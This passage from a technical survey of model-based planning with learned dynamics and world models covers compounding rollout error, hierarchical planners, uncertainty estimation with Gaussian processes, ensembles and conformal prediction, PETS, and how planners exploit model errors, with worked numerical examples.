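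This is a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. But it assumes that the one-step error stays below ε at every state the rollout visits, including predicted states that may be unlike any recorded one. A test on recorded transitions cannot verify this, because it measures the average error at real states. Lutter and colleagues describe how redundant measurements can lead a rollout to unfamiliar states. If a state contains the sine and cosine of an angle, every recorded pair lies on a circle. A small prediction error moves the pair off the circle, where the network has had no data and its output is arbitrary.

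One remedy is to add random noise to the inputs during training but keep the correct targets, so that the network learns to return to the circle. In one test by Lutter and colleagues, where a cup must catch a ball on a string, networks that predict a probability distribution could not solve the task without such noise. Too much noise made control worse.

### Training on longer rollouts

The standard one-step loss measures the error of a single prediction made from a true state. A multi-step loss sums the errors over M steps, with the model starting from a true state and then taking its own predictions as input. This trains the model on the kind of input it will receive during planning, but requires M model evaluations per training example.

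V-JEPA 2-AC is trained with both a one-step loss along each clip and a two-step rollout loss. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a family of larger latent models. Half of its loss comes from one-step predictions and half from rollouts, in which the model predicts the remaining frames from only the first few encoded frames and all the actions.

Lutter and colleagues found that training the dynamics model on rollouts of three to five steps worked best, even though they planned up to 125 steps ahead. The multi-step loss gave better control than the one-step loss for training rollouts of up to about ten steps. With much longer training rollouts, the prediction error over half a second kept falling, but control became worse on two of the systems, the ball in a cup and a finger that spins an object.

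### When better prediction gives worse control

The loss weights all recorded transitions equally, but a plan can depend on just a few of them. Suppose model A is wrong by 0.1 metres on each of 100 test transitions. Model B is exact on 99 of them and wrong by 0.5 metres on the last, which is next to a barrier. B's mean squared error is 0.0025, a quarter of A's 0.01. If the planner keeps 0.3 metres away from the barrier, B's one error can cause a crash, while A's errors are too small to cause one.

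Engineers train a dynamics model to make predictions but use it for control, a problem that Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a model's one-step likelihood, the probability it assigns to the recorded next states, did not always correlate with how well a planner performed with it. They also took a model that controlled a cart-pole well and altered its last layer until it controlled the cart-pole badly, though its likelihood stayed high.

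Lutter and colleagues trained models of a ball-in-a-cup system with different time steps. Only the models with a coarse step worked well for control, although their mean squared error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. For catching the ball, the model must not let it pass through the cup, but the ball's exact path after it hits the cup hardly matters. The average error barely changes if the model lets the ball pass through.

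Later evidence from larger models suggests the opposite. Zholus and colleagues trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 robot datasets. They found that the error of latent rollouts on held-out data strongly predicted how often planning succeeded, and that both improved predictably with training compute. Their evaluation covered more than 50,000 planning episodes on two robot platforms.

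These results are compatible because the groups compared different sets of models. The RoboJEPA models share one training recipe and one frozen encoder, and the largest is over 300 times the size of the smallest, so their errors differ widely and are measured in the same units. Lutter and colleagues also saw control improve as the error fell during training, but the error was no longer informative when they used it to choose between finished models with different designs. The error is therefore a reasonable guide to whether more data or a larger network is helping, but a poor one for choosing between two kinds of model.

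Latent models add a further complication because the encoder defines the units of the prediction error. If the encoder discards the gripper's position, prediction becomes easier but planning becomes harder. Zholus and colleagues found that their models improved predictably with size on the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not on its predecessor, V-JEPA 2.

### Planning on two time scales

On long tasks, hierarchical planners use two models to shorten both the rollout and the search. They plan a few large jumps towards the goal with a coarse model, then use a fine model to find the actions for the next jump.

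With L = 1.1, three ten-step jumps of the coarse model have a lower error bound than 30 single steps of the fine model only if the error of one jump is below 0.16, the bound for ten single steps in a row. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on recordings of a real robot arm. The fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but from 1.5 seconds on, a single jump of the coarse model was more accurate than the chain of single steps.

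The HWM system gives the coarse model its own actions. A network compresses a sequence of ordinary actions into a short vector called a macro-action, which has four numbers for the robot arm, and the coarse model learns to predict the state each macro-action leads to. The planner uses CEM to find the best macro-actions, takes the first predicted state as a subgoal, and uses CEM again to find ordinary actions that reach it. Both levels replan as new observations arrive.

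Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, present ID-WM, which leaves actions out of its coarse model. That model is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample resembling its training data, and it is trained on pairs of states a fixed number of steps apart. Given the present state and a vector of Gaussian noise, it produces one state that the system could reach in that many steps. From a given state, each noise vector always produces the same distinct result, so a planner can search over the noise as if it were an action.

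1. CEM searches for five noise vectors that produce a chain of five subgoals, the last of which should lie close to the goal. A penalty on unusually large noise values keeps the search away from vectors that produce unrealistic jumps.
2. For the first subgoal, CEM searches for five actions with the fine model. The system carries them out and measures its new state.
3. The planner does the same for the other four subgoals, then plans a new chain from the state it has reached, up to 15 times in all.

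Each action covers five simulator steps, so consecutive subgoals are 25 steps apart and a full chain covers 125.

Zhou and colleagues tested ID-WM on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, using random starting positions and goals. The models received positions and velocities, not images. ID-WM failed in 23% of trials, while a single-level planner with the same number of CEM samples and the same total horizon failed in 79%. ID-WM took 53 seconds per goal, compared with 17 for the single-level planner. Given three times as many replans to make up for the difference in time, the single-level planner still failed in 72% of trials.

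ID-WM failed far more often when its subgoals were closer together. With extra training data made by shifting and rotating the recordings, it failed in 4% of trials with five subgoals spaced five actions apart, and in 94% with 25 subgoals spaced one action apart, which covered the same total distance.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the single-level planner suffers from compounding prediction error rather than too little search. Their experiment does not fully separate the two, because extra replans give the planner more attempts, but each attempt still draws 300 samples over the same long horizon. *IMWM* (2026) tested this more directly by replacing the learned predictor with the true dynamics and leaving the CEM budget unchanged. Planning still failed on two tasks, moving cubes with a simulated arm and steering between two rooms, so search was the bottleneck there. Adding a second model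 that proposes promising actions cut the failure rate on the cube task from about 34% to 5%. PushT was not one of the two tasks, so compounding error may still explain most failures on it.

When the planner sees PushT only through images, failure rates depend strongly on how far away the goal is. Two papers report them, and each compares a hierarchical planner with flat (single-level) planning using DINO-WM:

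| Planner | Reported by | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, flat | Zhang and colleagues | 16% | 45% | 83% |
| HWM | Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 22% | 39% |
| DINO-WM, flat | Zhou and colleagues | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| HWM, reimplemented | Zhou and colleagues | 4% | 54% | 86% |
| ID-WM | Zhou and colleagues | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Both papers find that planning at two levels works better than planning at one, and that the gap is much larger at 50 steps than at 25. The table does not establish which hierarchical planner is better, because Zhou and colleagues had no official code for this version of HWM and wrote their own implementation, which failed far more often at 50 and 75 steps than the original did. With random goals, all the image-based planners did badly, and ID-WM still failed in 74% of trials.

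### Trials on robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. The only visual input was one uncalibrated colour camera. When asked only to move the gripper to the position in a goal image, the robot brought it within 4 centimetres of the target in all three cases they show. But over ten trials per task in each laboratory, it failed to grasp a cup in 35% of cases and a box in 75%.

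Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere failed less often, in 20% of trials with the cup and 35% with the box. But for this task the planner received three images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the final scene. A person had therefore already divided the task into steps that the planner could complete with a short horizon.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the first two images, leaving only the final one, the flat V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed in every trial. The distance to the goal image doesn't help at the start of this task, because the arm has to move away from its final position to fetch the object. HWM, which used the same architecture and training data for its fine model, failed in 30% of trials with the cup and 40% with the box. When opening and closing drawers, it failed in 30% of trials, compared with 70% for the flat planner.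 The 50 trials per object were ten arrangements repeated five times each. The repeats mostly had the same outcome, so the results are weaker evidence about new arrangements than 50 independent trials would be.

These are among the best published results of 2026 for planning with a latent model on a real arm, and they compare well with those of trained policies. In the same comparison, π0.5-DROID, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions, failed in 32% of the cup trials and 64% of the box trials. It was trained on far more data, but the two systems received their goals in different forms.

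Zholus and colleagues report that larger models also had higher success rates at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real Franka arm. In their tests, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often accidentally opened it and dropped the object.

A model that already has broad training may need little data from a new setting. *World Action Planner* (2026) took a world model trained on a limited amount of simulation data and fine-tuned it on ten failed attempts by a real robot arm to put cans in a basket. The model then correctly predicted a successful placement, even for a can whose colour did not appear in those attempts.

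V-JEPA 2-AC, HWM and RoboJEPA all return a single prediction for each action sequence, with no indication of how reliable that prediction is. Assran and colleagues dealt with this by manually limiting each action to a movement of about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the training data.

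## Measuring the model's uncertainty and carrying it through a plan

Limiting the size of each action, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, keeps the planner away from unfamiliar movements but doesn't measure how unreliable a prediction is. Some dynamics models return a variance with each prediction, which a planner can use to estimate the uncertainty of a whole plan. That estimate may be wrong if the variances are too small or if the planner combines the variances of successive steps incorrectly.

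### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an engineer trains three networks on recordings of a cart and uses each to predict how far the cart will move when commanded to move 1 metre. The networks predict means of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, each with a variance of 0.04.

The variance of 0.04 is the networks' estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the engineer collects. The cart's wheels might slip by a different amount each time, for instance. The disagreement between the three means is a measure of the epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the dynamics that more data would reduce. The two parts add up by the law of total variance, which *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) applies to this kind of model:

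total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The means differ from their average by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so their variance is 0.08/3, or about 0.027. The total is 0.067, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 26 centimetres. With many more recordings the three means should converge, and the total should fall towards 0.04.

The distinction matters when a system chooses its own training data. Chua and colleagues point out that an exploration algorithm based only on total variance may keep choosing actions with random results, from which it can learn nothing.

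*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains, however, that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the model. If the cart runs over both carpet and tile, and the state doesn't include the floor type, the resulting variation looks like noise. With a floor sensor, much of it becomes predictable.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that isn't random remains no matter how much data comes from the usual source, yet disappears after a single observation of another kind. For example, one test on ice gives more information about how a car brakes there than a million recordings of it braking on dry roads. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the usual distinction between random uncertainty and uncertainty that more data can reduce contradictory, and proposes replacing it. The distinction is still useful for planning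 as long as "more data" means data from the states and actions that the planner will use.

### Variance from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process computes its variance with a formula. Let z be a new input (a state and an action) and let y be the list of recorded outputs, such as corrections to a physical model. The kernel κ gives the assumed covariance between the outputs at two inputs. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k is the vector of kernel values between z and each recorded input, and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Then

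mean(z) = kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹y

variance(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k

The first term of the variance, κ(z, z), is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the reduction due to the recordings. This variance covers only the epistemic uncertainty, and the noise variance is added to it.

Suppose the model is fitted to a single recording with a noise variance of 0.1, using the common kernel κ(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function may vary. The model's variance at the recorded input is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. With ℓ = 1, it rises to 0.67 one unit away and approaches 1 at larger distances.

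The recorded outputs y do not appear in the variance formula, so for a given kernel the variance depends on where the data are and not on how well the predictions fit them. If the engineer sets ℓ to 10 in the same example, the variance one unit away drops from 0.67 to 0.10 without any new data, because the engineer has now assumed that the function hardly changes over that distance.

Engineers usually choose ℓ by maximising the likelihood of the data, but this can also go wrong when there are few recordings. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on wavy terrain, where the terrain's height was not measured along one stretch. The Gaussian process gave a wide uncertainty band over that stretch when its settings were well chosen, but its predictions were biased and overconfident when the settings were wrong. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of recordings, so fitting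 twice as much data takes about eight times as long.

### Variance from an ensemble

A probabilistic neural network has two outputs for each predicted number, a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a Gaussian is, apart from constants, the sum over all recorded values x of

(x − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

If σ² is too small, the first term penalizes every error heavily, and if it is too large, the second term grows. For a fixed error, the sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to output the typical squared error for inputs like the current one.

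A single network of this kind estimates the noise but not the uncertainty due to missing data. To estimate the latter, Chua and colleagues trained an ensemble, giving each network its own bootstrap dataset. They built each dataset by drawing N transitions at random with replacement from the N recorded, so some transitions appeared several times and, on average, about 37% did not appear at all. The networks agree where data are plentiful because they fit the same points, but nothing in the training forces them to agree elsewhere. In a test on a noisy sine curve with a gap in the data, the networks agreed near the recorded points and tended to disagree farther away.

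Far from the data, both parts of the estimate can be wrong. The loss doesn't constrain σ² at inputs that never occur in training, and Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. They limited it to the range of variances found on the training data, which prevents the extremes but doesn't make the value correct. The disagreement between networks isn't reliable there either. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a finite ensemble isn't guaranteed to give meaningful estimates for extreme inputs, and networks that agree can all be wrong. The paper also examines deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of features from a neural network. It proves that this model's epistemic uncertainty grows far from the training data, but the model doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

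### Calibration and conformal prediction

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For the cart, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres gives a 90% interval from 0.58 to 1.42 metres. If the model is calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the real distance in 90% of trials. If they contain it in only 70%, the model is overconfident.

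Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a bound with a stated coverage probability. The most common version is split conformal prediction.

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set only.
2. Compute a score for each of the n calibration examples, such as the distance between the predicted and the real next state.
3. Choose a permitted failure probability α. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
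4. For each new prediction, use q as the bound on the error.

With 19 calibration errors and α = 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest error. The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Before anyone sees the values, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list of all 20 errors. It exceeds q only if it takes one of the last two places, and the probability of that is 2/20, or 10%.

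The coverage holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model has large calibration errors and so gets a large q.

A single q for all inputs gives needlessly wide bounds where prediction is easy. One remedy is to divide each error by the model's standard deviation before sorting. If q is then 2.1, the bound at each input is 2.1 times the standard deviation there. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use a version of this for a latent world model. They train a network to predict the covariance of the latent error, which defines an ellipsoid around each prediction, and then use conformal prediction to set the ellipsoid's size. If the covariance network is inaccurate, the ellipsoids have the wrong shape and may be too large to be useful, but they keep their coverage.

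The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and test cases. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) stresses that coverage varies with the calibration set. With 99 calibration scores and α = 1%, about one set in seven produces a bound that fails more than 2% of the time. Coverage can also differ between situations. If a car spends 80% of its time on straights, where the bound always holds, and 20% in bends, where it holds half the time, the overall coverage is 90%.

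### The price of a guarantee over a whole plan

The bound must hold at every step of the plan. Suppose the plan has ten steps and the total probability of failure must not exceed 10%. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a rule called the union bound. Allowing each step a failure probability of 1% is therefore enough, whether or not failures at different steps are related.

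At 1%, the required position in the sorted list is 0.99(n + 1), rounded up. With 98 calibration errors, this is position 99, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires at least 99 errors, and with exactly 99 it equals the largest one, so a single outlier would determine it. In general, a failure limit δ over H steps requires at least H/δ − 1 errors for a finite bound, or 4,999 for a 1% limit over 50 steps.

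Nath and colleagues divide their failure limit over the horizon in this way. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound naive and gets tighter bounds by calculating one score for each whole trajectory. A 10% limit over the plan then needs only nine calibration trajectories for a finite bound.

A bound on one-step errors also has to be extended to rollouts, where errors compound. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, split the error at each step into two parts. The first is the model's one-step error at the real state, which is at most q if the conformal bound holds. The second arises because the model's input was the predicted state instead of the real one. This part is at most L times the previous error, where L is now the largest factor by which the learned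 model can stretch the distance between two states. The bound after h steps is then

q(1 + L + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

This is the same series as in the earlier bound on compounding errors, but here the engineer can limit L when training the model, and the calibration only has to cover errors at real states, which recordings can provide.

Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues compared this with other ways to calibrate a five-step rollout, using a simulated rotating system without a controller:

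| Errors used for calibration | Guarantee for the whole rollout | Result over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step errors, with the same bound at every step | No | Coverage fell quickly |
| One-step errors, with the bound growing through L | Yes, if each step gets a share of the failure limit | High coverage with medium-sized bounds |
| Errors at each step, calibrated separately | Only if each step gets a share of the failure limit | High coverage with larger bounds |
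| The largest error on each trajectory | Yes | High coverage, but bounds far too wide at early steps |

The bounds in the last row are too wide at early steps because the method applies the largest error in the rollout to every step, and that error usually occurs late. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) avoids this by dividing the error at each step by a typical error for that step before taking the maximum. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) also calibrates scaled errors on complete trajectories, so that one bound covers all steps at once.

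All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint probability distribution. The ranking argument needs this assumption to make the new error equally likely to take any place in the list. Successive transitions from one trajectory generally violate it, because each state depends on the one before. Complete trajectories satisfy it if they are independent and collected under the same conditions as the test trajectory.

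A planner can violate the assumption by driving differently from the calibration runs. If the calibration data come from a cautious human driver, q describes the model's errors under cautious driving, and a planner that takes bends at the limit of grip may encounter much larger errors. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues draw their calibration states from the system's long-run distribution and acknowledge that changing the controller can alter it. Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from randomised runs with varied starting states and goals. This makes the assumption more plausible, but they must still assume that the errors under their planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Other methods widen the bounds after failures occur, which is too late if the first plan has to be safe.

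### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

After one step, the predicted state is a probability distribution, and the model has to process that whole distribution to predict the second step. Planners do this in several ways.

The simplest method passes only the mean prediction from each step to the next. This needs one rollout per action sequence, but the result doesn't show how far the prediction has drifted.

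A second option is to approximate the distribution at every step by a Gaussian. Linearisation replaces the model near the predicted mean by a straight line with slope A, so that

V(k+1) = A²V(k) + s²(k)

where V is the variance of the predicted state and s² is the variance the model adds at that step. This is quick but inaccurate where the model curves strongly. If the next state is x² and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope at the mean is zero, so linearisation gives the next state a mean and variance of zero. The correct values are 1 and 2. Moment matching computes the correct mean and variance, where that is possible, and then uses a Gaussian with those values. Even this Gaussian gives some probability to negative states, although x² is never negative. If a car will either grip or slide, a single Gaussian is centred between the two outcomes, on a path the car will not take.

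A third option is to sample individual states, called particles. The planner starts many particles at the measured state, uses the model to draw a random next state for each, and repeats. Particles can represent any distribution, including one with separate groups for gripping and sliding, but 20 particles require 20 times as many model evaluations as the mean alone.

Planners that use a Gaussian or particles also have to account for the correlation between errors at different steps. If the cart really moves 0.8 metres per command, it does so at every step, so a network that predicts 0.8 is either right throughout the plan or wrong throughout. After ten commands of 1 metre, the three networks predict means of 8, 10 and 12 metres, which have a variance of 2.67. The noise is independent at each step and adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, which gives a standard deviation of 1.75 metres. A planner that treats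 the networks' disagreement as independent noise at each step gets a variance of 10 × 0.067 = 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.82 metres, less than half the correct value.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, found this mistake in many established methods for Gaussian processes. One of their examples is a system that keeps 95% of its state at each step and adds an unknown constant offset. In the long run, the spread due to the offset is 20 times the offset's standard deviation, but a method that draws a new offset at every step gives only 3.2 times. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, confirmed that earlier work had wrongly assumed independence and extended the analysis to continuous-time models.

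Keeping the correlations requires more computation. Sampling exact trajectories from a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the horizon. Hewing and colleagues also propose a linearised method that keeps the correlations and needs computation that grows with the square of the horizon. This method was almost perfect for the unknown offset but had large errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. Schoellig and colleagues still list ignoring these correlations as a simplification that planners may make.

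### PETS

In 2018, model-based reinforcement learning had a problem with both of its main types of model. Gaussian processes learned from few data but became too slow for large datasets and struggled with abrupt changes such as contact with the ground. Neural networks could represent such systems but overfitted when data were scarce, and a planner that used them learned quickly and then levelled off below the performance of the best trained policies. Chua and colleagues addressed this with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which combines an ensemble, particles and CEM:

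1. A random controller runs for one trial to collect the first data.
2. Five probabilistic networks train on five bootstrap datasets.
3. At each time step, CEM proposes action sequences. The planner rolls out each sequence with 20 particles, each of which uses one of the five networks, and averages their costs.
4. The system carries out the first action of the best sequence, records the result and plans again.
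5. After the trial, the networks train again on all the data so far, and the next trial begins.

The researchers tested two particle schemes. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout. TS1 treats the disagreement between networks as independent noise at each step, as in the incorrect calculation for the cart, while TS∞ preserves the correlation between steps. TS∞ also keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate. The aleatoric part is the average variance among particles that share a network, and the epistemic part is the variance between the networks' averages.

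The hardest of the four simulated tasks was half-cheetah, in which a two-legged body with six motors learns to run. PETS matched the final performance of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training policies, with 125 times fewer samples. It needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic, a more data-efficient method. On every task it learned in fewer than 100 trials or 100,000 time steps. At half-cheetah's 100 steps per second, that is less than 17 minutes of simulated running.

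Chua and colleagues also replaced the parts of PETS one at a time and found that the choice of model mattered more than the propagation method. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, where a Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better. Single probabilistic networks came next, followed by ensembles of networks without a variance output, and single networks without one did worst. More elaborate propagation brought only minor improvements, although moment matching was unreliable on half-cheetah. So the ensemble and the likelihood loss probably helped mainly by improving the model, and less by measuring the uncertainty of each plan.

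Propagation did make the planner less sensitive to an overly long horizon. The particles spread out over time until their average cost hardly depended on the later actions, so unreliable predictions had less influence on the plan. With a deterministic network, a long horizon led to poor performance.

PETS minimises expected cost, so it averages over the uncertainty without penalising it. Suppose one plan has a cost of 10 for every particle, while another has a cost of 0 for 18 of the 20 particles and 90 for the other two. PETS chooses the second plan because its average cost is 9, even if the two high-cost particles represent crashes.

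The spread can still affect the average cost, depending on the shape of the cost function. When the cost is the squared distance to the target, more spread means a higher expected cost. A cost that stops rising beyond a certain distance can make an uncertain plan look better. For example, if the cost is the distance from the target in metres, capped at 1, a plan certain to end 2 metres away costs 1, while a plan equally likely to end at the target or 4 metres away costs 0.5 on average.

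Later systems use the two kinds of uncertainty for different purposes. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) extends PETS to PETSUS, which calculates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately at each step of a plan. With extra terms in its objective, the planner can then avoid risk while looking for informative data. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) combines a deep ensemble with conformal bounds to tighten the safety constraints of a car that follows another. Nath and colleagues use one learned covariance with conformal calibration instead of an ensemble. Large latent world models such as V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA do not use ensembles.

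### When planning with the mean is enough

If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and independent noise with a mean of zero is added to the state, a planner can ignore the noise and still choose the optimal action. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence.

A one-step example shows why. Let the next state be x + u + w, where w is noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the cost be the square of the next state plus ru², where r is the price of control effort. The expected cost is

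(x + u)² + ru² + σ²

The noise adds σ² to the cost of every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. Over several steps, the controller still has to measure the state and replan, because it can only correct for noise after it occurs.

Planning with the mean often works well outside this special case too. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for small noise, the extra cost of ignoring the noise grows only with the fourth power of its standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation therefore cuts the extra cost to about a sixteenth. The proof covers nonlinear systems with smooth dynamics and costs, independent noise and no constraints. This result helps explain why standard MPC, which plans with a single predicted trajectory, performs so well in practice.

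Certainty equivalence fails when the dynamics have unknown parameters, even if they are linear. Suppose the cart is 1 metre from its target and moves b times the commanded distance u, where b has a mean of 1 and a variance of s². The expected squared distance from the target is

(1 − u)² + s²u²

Now the uncertainty term depends on the action, and the best command is 1/(1 + s²) metres instead of 1 metre. The ensemble's variance of 0.027 changes the best command only slightly, to 0.97 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best command is 0.8 metres and its expected cost is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the command based on the mean. The same happens with a Gaussian process or an ensemble whenever the prediction's variance changes with the action.

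If the cart will move again, its first movement also provides information about b. When measurements are noisy, a larger movement gives a better estimate of b, which may justify worse performance now. Neither planning with the mean nor the averaging in PETS accounts for this, because both compare fixed action sequences and leave out what the system will learn while carrying them out.

Constraints also break certainty equivalence, and Messerer and colleagues give an example in which their fourth-power result fails once the state has a limit. If the cart should stop as close as possible to a wall 1 metre away, planning with the mean gives a command of 1 metre. When the error is symmetric around the mean, the cart then hits the wall in half of all runs, however small the error is. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 26 centimetres, the planner has to aim 42 centimetres short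 of the wall to reduce that probability to 5%, and it cannot calculate this distance from the mean alone.

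## Why planners pick plans that the model gets wrong

Aiming 42 centimetres short of the wall limits collisions to 5% only if the model's error on the chosen plan is typical of its errors in general. This is unlikely, because planners compare many plans and keep the one with the lowest predicted cost. The predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates the true cost. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner selects actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

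### The cheapest-looking candidate

Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 10, and the model's cost predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction tends to be too low. It averages about 8.5 with 10 candidates, 7.5 with 100, and 6.8 with 1,000, while the true cost of the chosen plan is still 10.

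Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at about σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates whose errors have standard deviation σ. For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives 3.7σ instead of the exact 3.2σ, but it shows how the gap grows. Doubling the model's error doubles the gap, while increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million widens it by only about 40%.

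The curse also makes safety margins too small. A margin of two standard deviations covers the model's underestimate of cost for about 98% of plans picked at random. It is almost always too small for the plan with the lowest predicted cost out of 1,000, because that plan's error is typically more than three standard deviations. Conformal bounds have the same weakness unless the calibration plans were selected in the same way.

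A model's prediction errors for different plans are rarely independent. For example, if it overestimates the grip of a car's tyres, it underestimates the cost of every fast plan. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects which one the planner picks. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the lowest predicted cost among 1,000 candidates is about 8.4 on average.

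When the candidates' true costs differ, model errors can also make the planner choose a worse plan. Suppose one plan costs 8 and all the others cost 10, with independent errors as before. The planner picks the good plan about 67% of the time from ten candidates, but only 12% of the time from 1,000, because at least one of the 999 bad plans is likely to have a large error in its favour. If instead one in ten candidates costs 8 regardless of the size of the search, the planner picks a good plan from 1,000 candidates about 99% of the time. Whether a larger search improves or worsens the choice therefore depends on how many good plans it adds along with the bad ones.

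Jia and colleagues prove that, on average, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 ln N). Their proof assumes that the candidates were fixed without regard to the model's errors. CEM and gradient-based planners break this assumption because they use the model's predictions to decide which plans to try next.

### How the search moves towards the errors

Suppose the true cost of an action u is 10 + (u − 1)², and the model underestimates it by 2u. A gradient-based planner starts at u = 0, where the true and predicted costs are both 11. As u rises to 1, the true cost falls to its minimum of 10 and the predicted cost falls to 8. The planner continues to u = 2, where the predicted cost reaches its minimum of 7 but the true cost is 11 again, the same as at the start. If the model had underestimated every action's cost by the same amount, the planner would have stopped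 at u = 1.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write this in general form. If ε(u) is the model's optimism, the amount by which it underestimates the cost, then the direction in which a gradient-based planner moves is

−∇(predicted cost) = −∇(true cost) + ∇ε

The first term improves the plan, and the second increases how much the model overestimates the plan's quality. Even a small error can mislead the planner if the error changes quickly from one action to the next.

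To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a latent world model with three levels. At 720 states they stopped the gradient search after different numbers of steps, executed the plan and reset the simulator. The true distance to the subgoal, measured in the latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and true distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

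They then took eight plans from each of three sources at 300 states and compared the model's ranking with the results of executing them:

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best plan | True error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network that proposes actions for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

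Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model ranked the optimised plans no better than chance. The same model could rank recorded actions, which came from similar starting states. But those actions were not chosen to reach the goal, so they made poor plans, and the model's pick among the optimised plans still ended closer to the goal. The proposal network did best because its plans were directed at the goal and also resembled the model's training data.

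### A reactor over its pressure limit

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They simulated a chemical reactor with three valves and trained a recurrent neural network on about half a million steps of operation under conventional controllers. A gradient-based planner then used the network to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The planner optimised a 30-hour plan for 10,000 iterations, with a pressure target below the reactor's shutdown limit.

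The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. It looked good in the model, but when Boney and colleagues ran it in the simulator, the trajectory strayed far from the prediction and the pressure exceeded the limit. They compare planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input until a trained network gives a chosen wrong output. By this reasoning, a more efficient optimiser makes the problem worse.

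Exploitation also seemed to depend on the number of action variables. Planners did not noticeably exploit the model when balancing a pole on a cart, which takes one action variable. They did on half-cheetah, which takes six, and gradient-based planning did so far more than CEM. With models trained by PETS, gradient-based planning on half-cheetah failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states. PETS averages costs over an ensemble, so averaging alone did not prevent exploitation.

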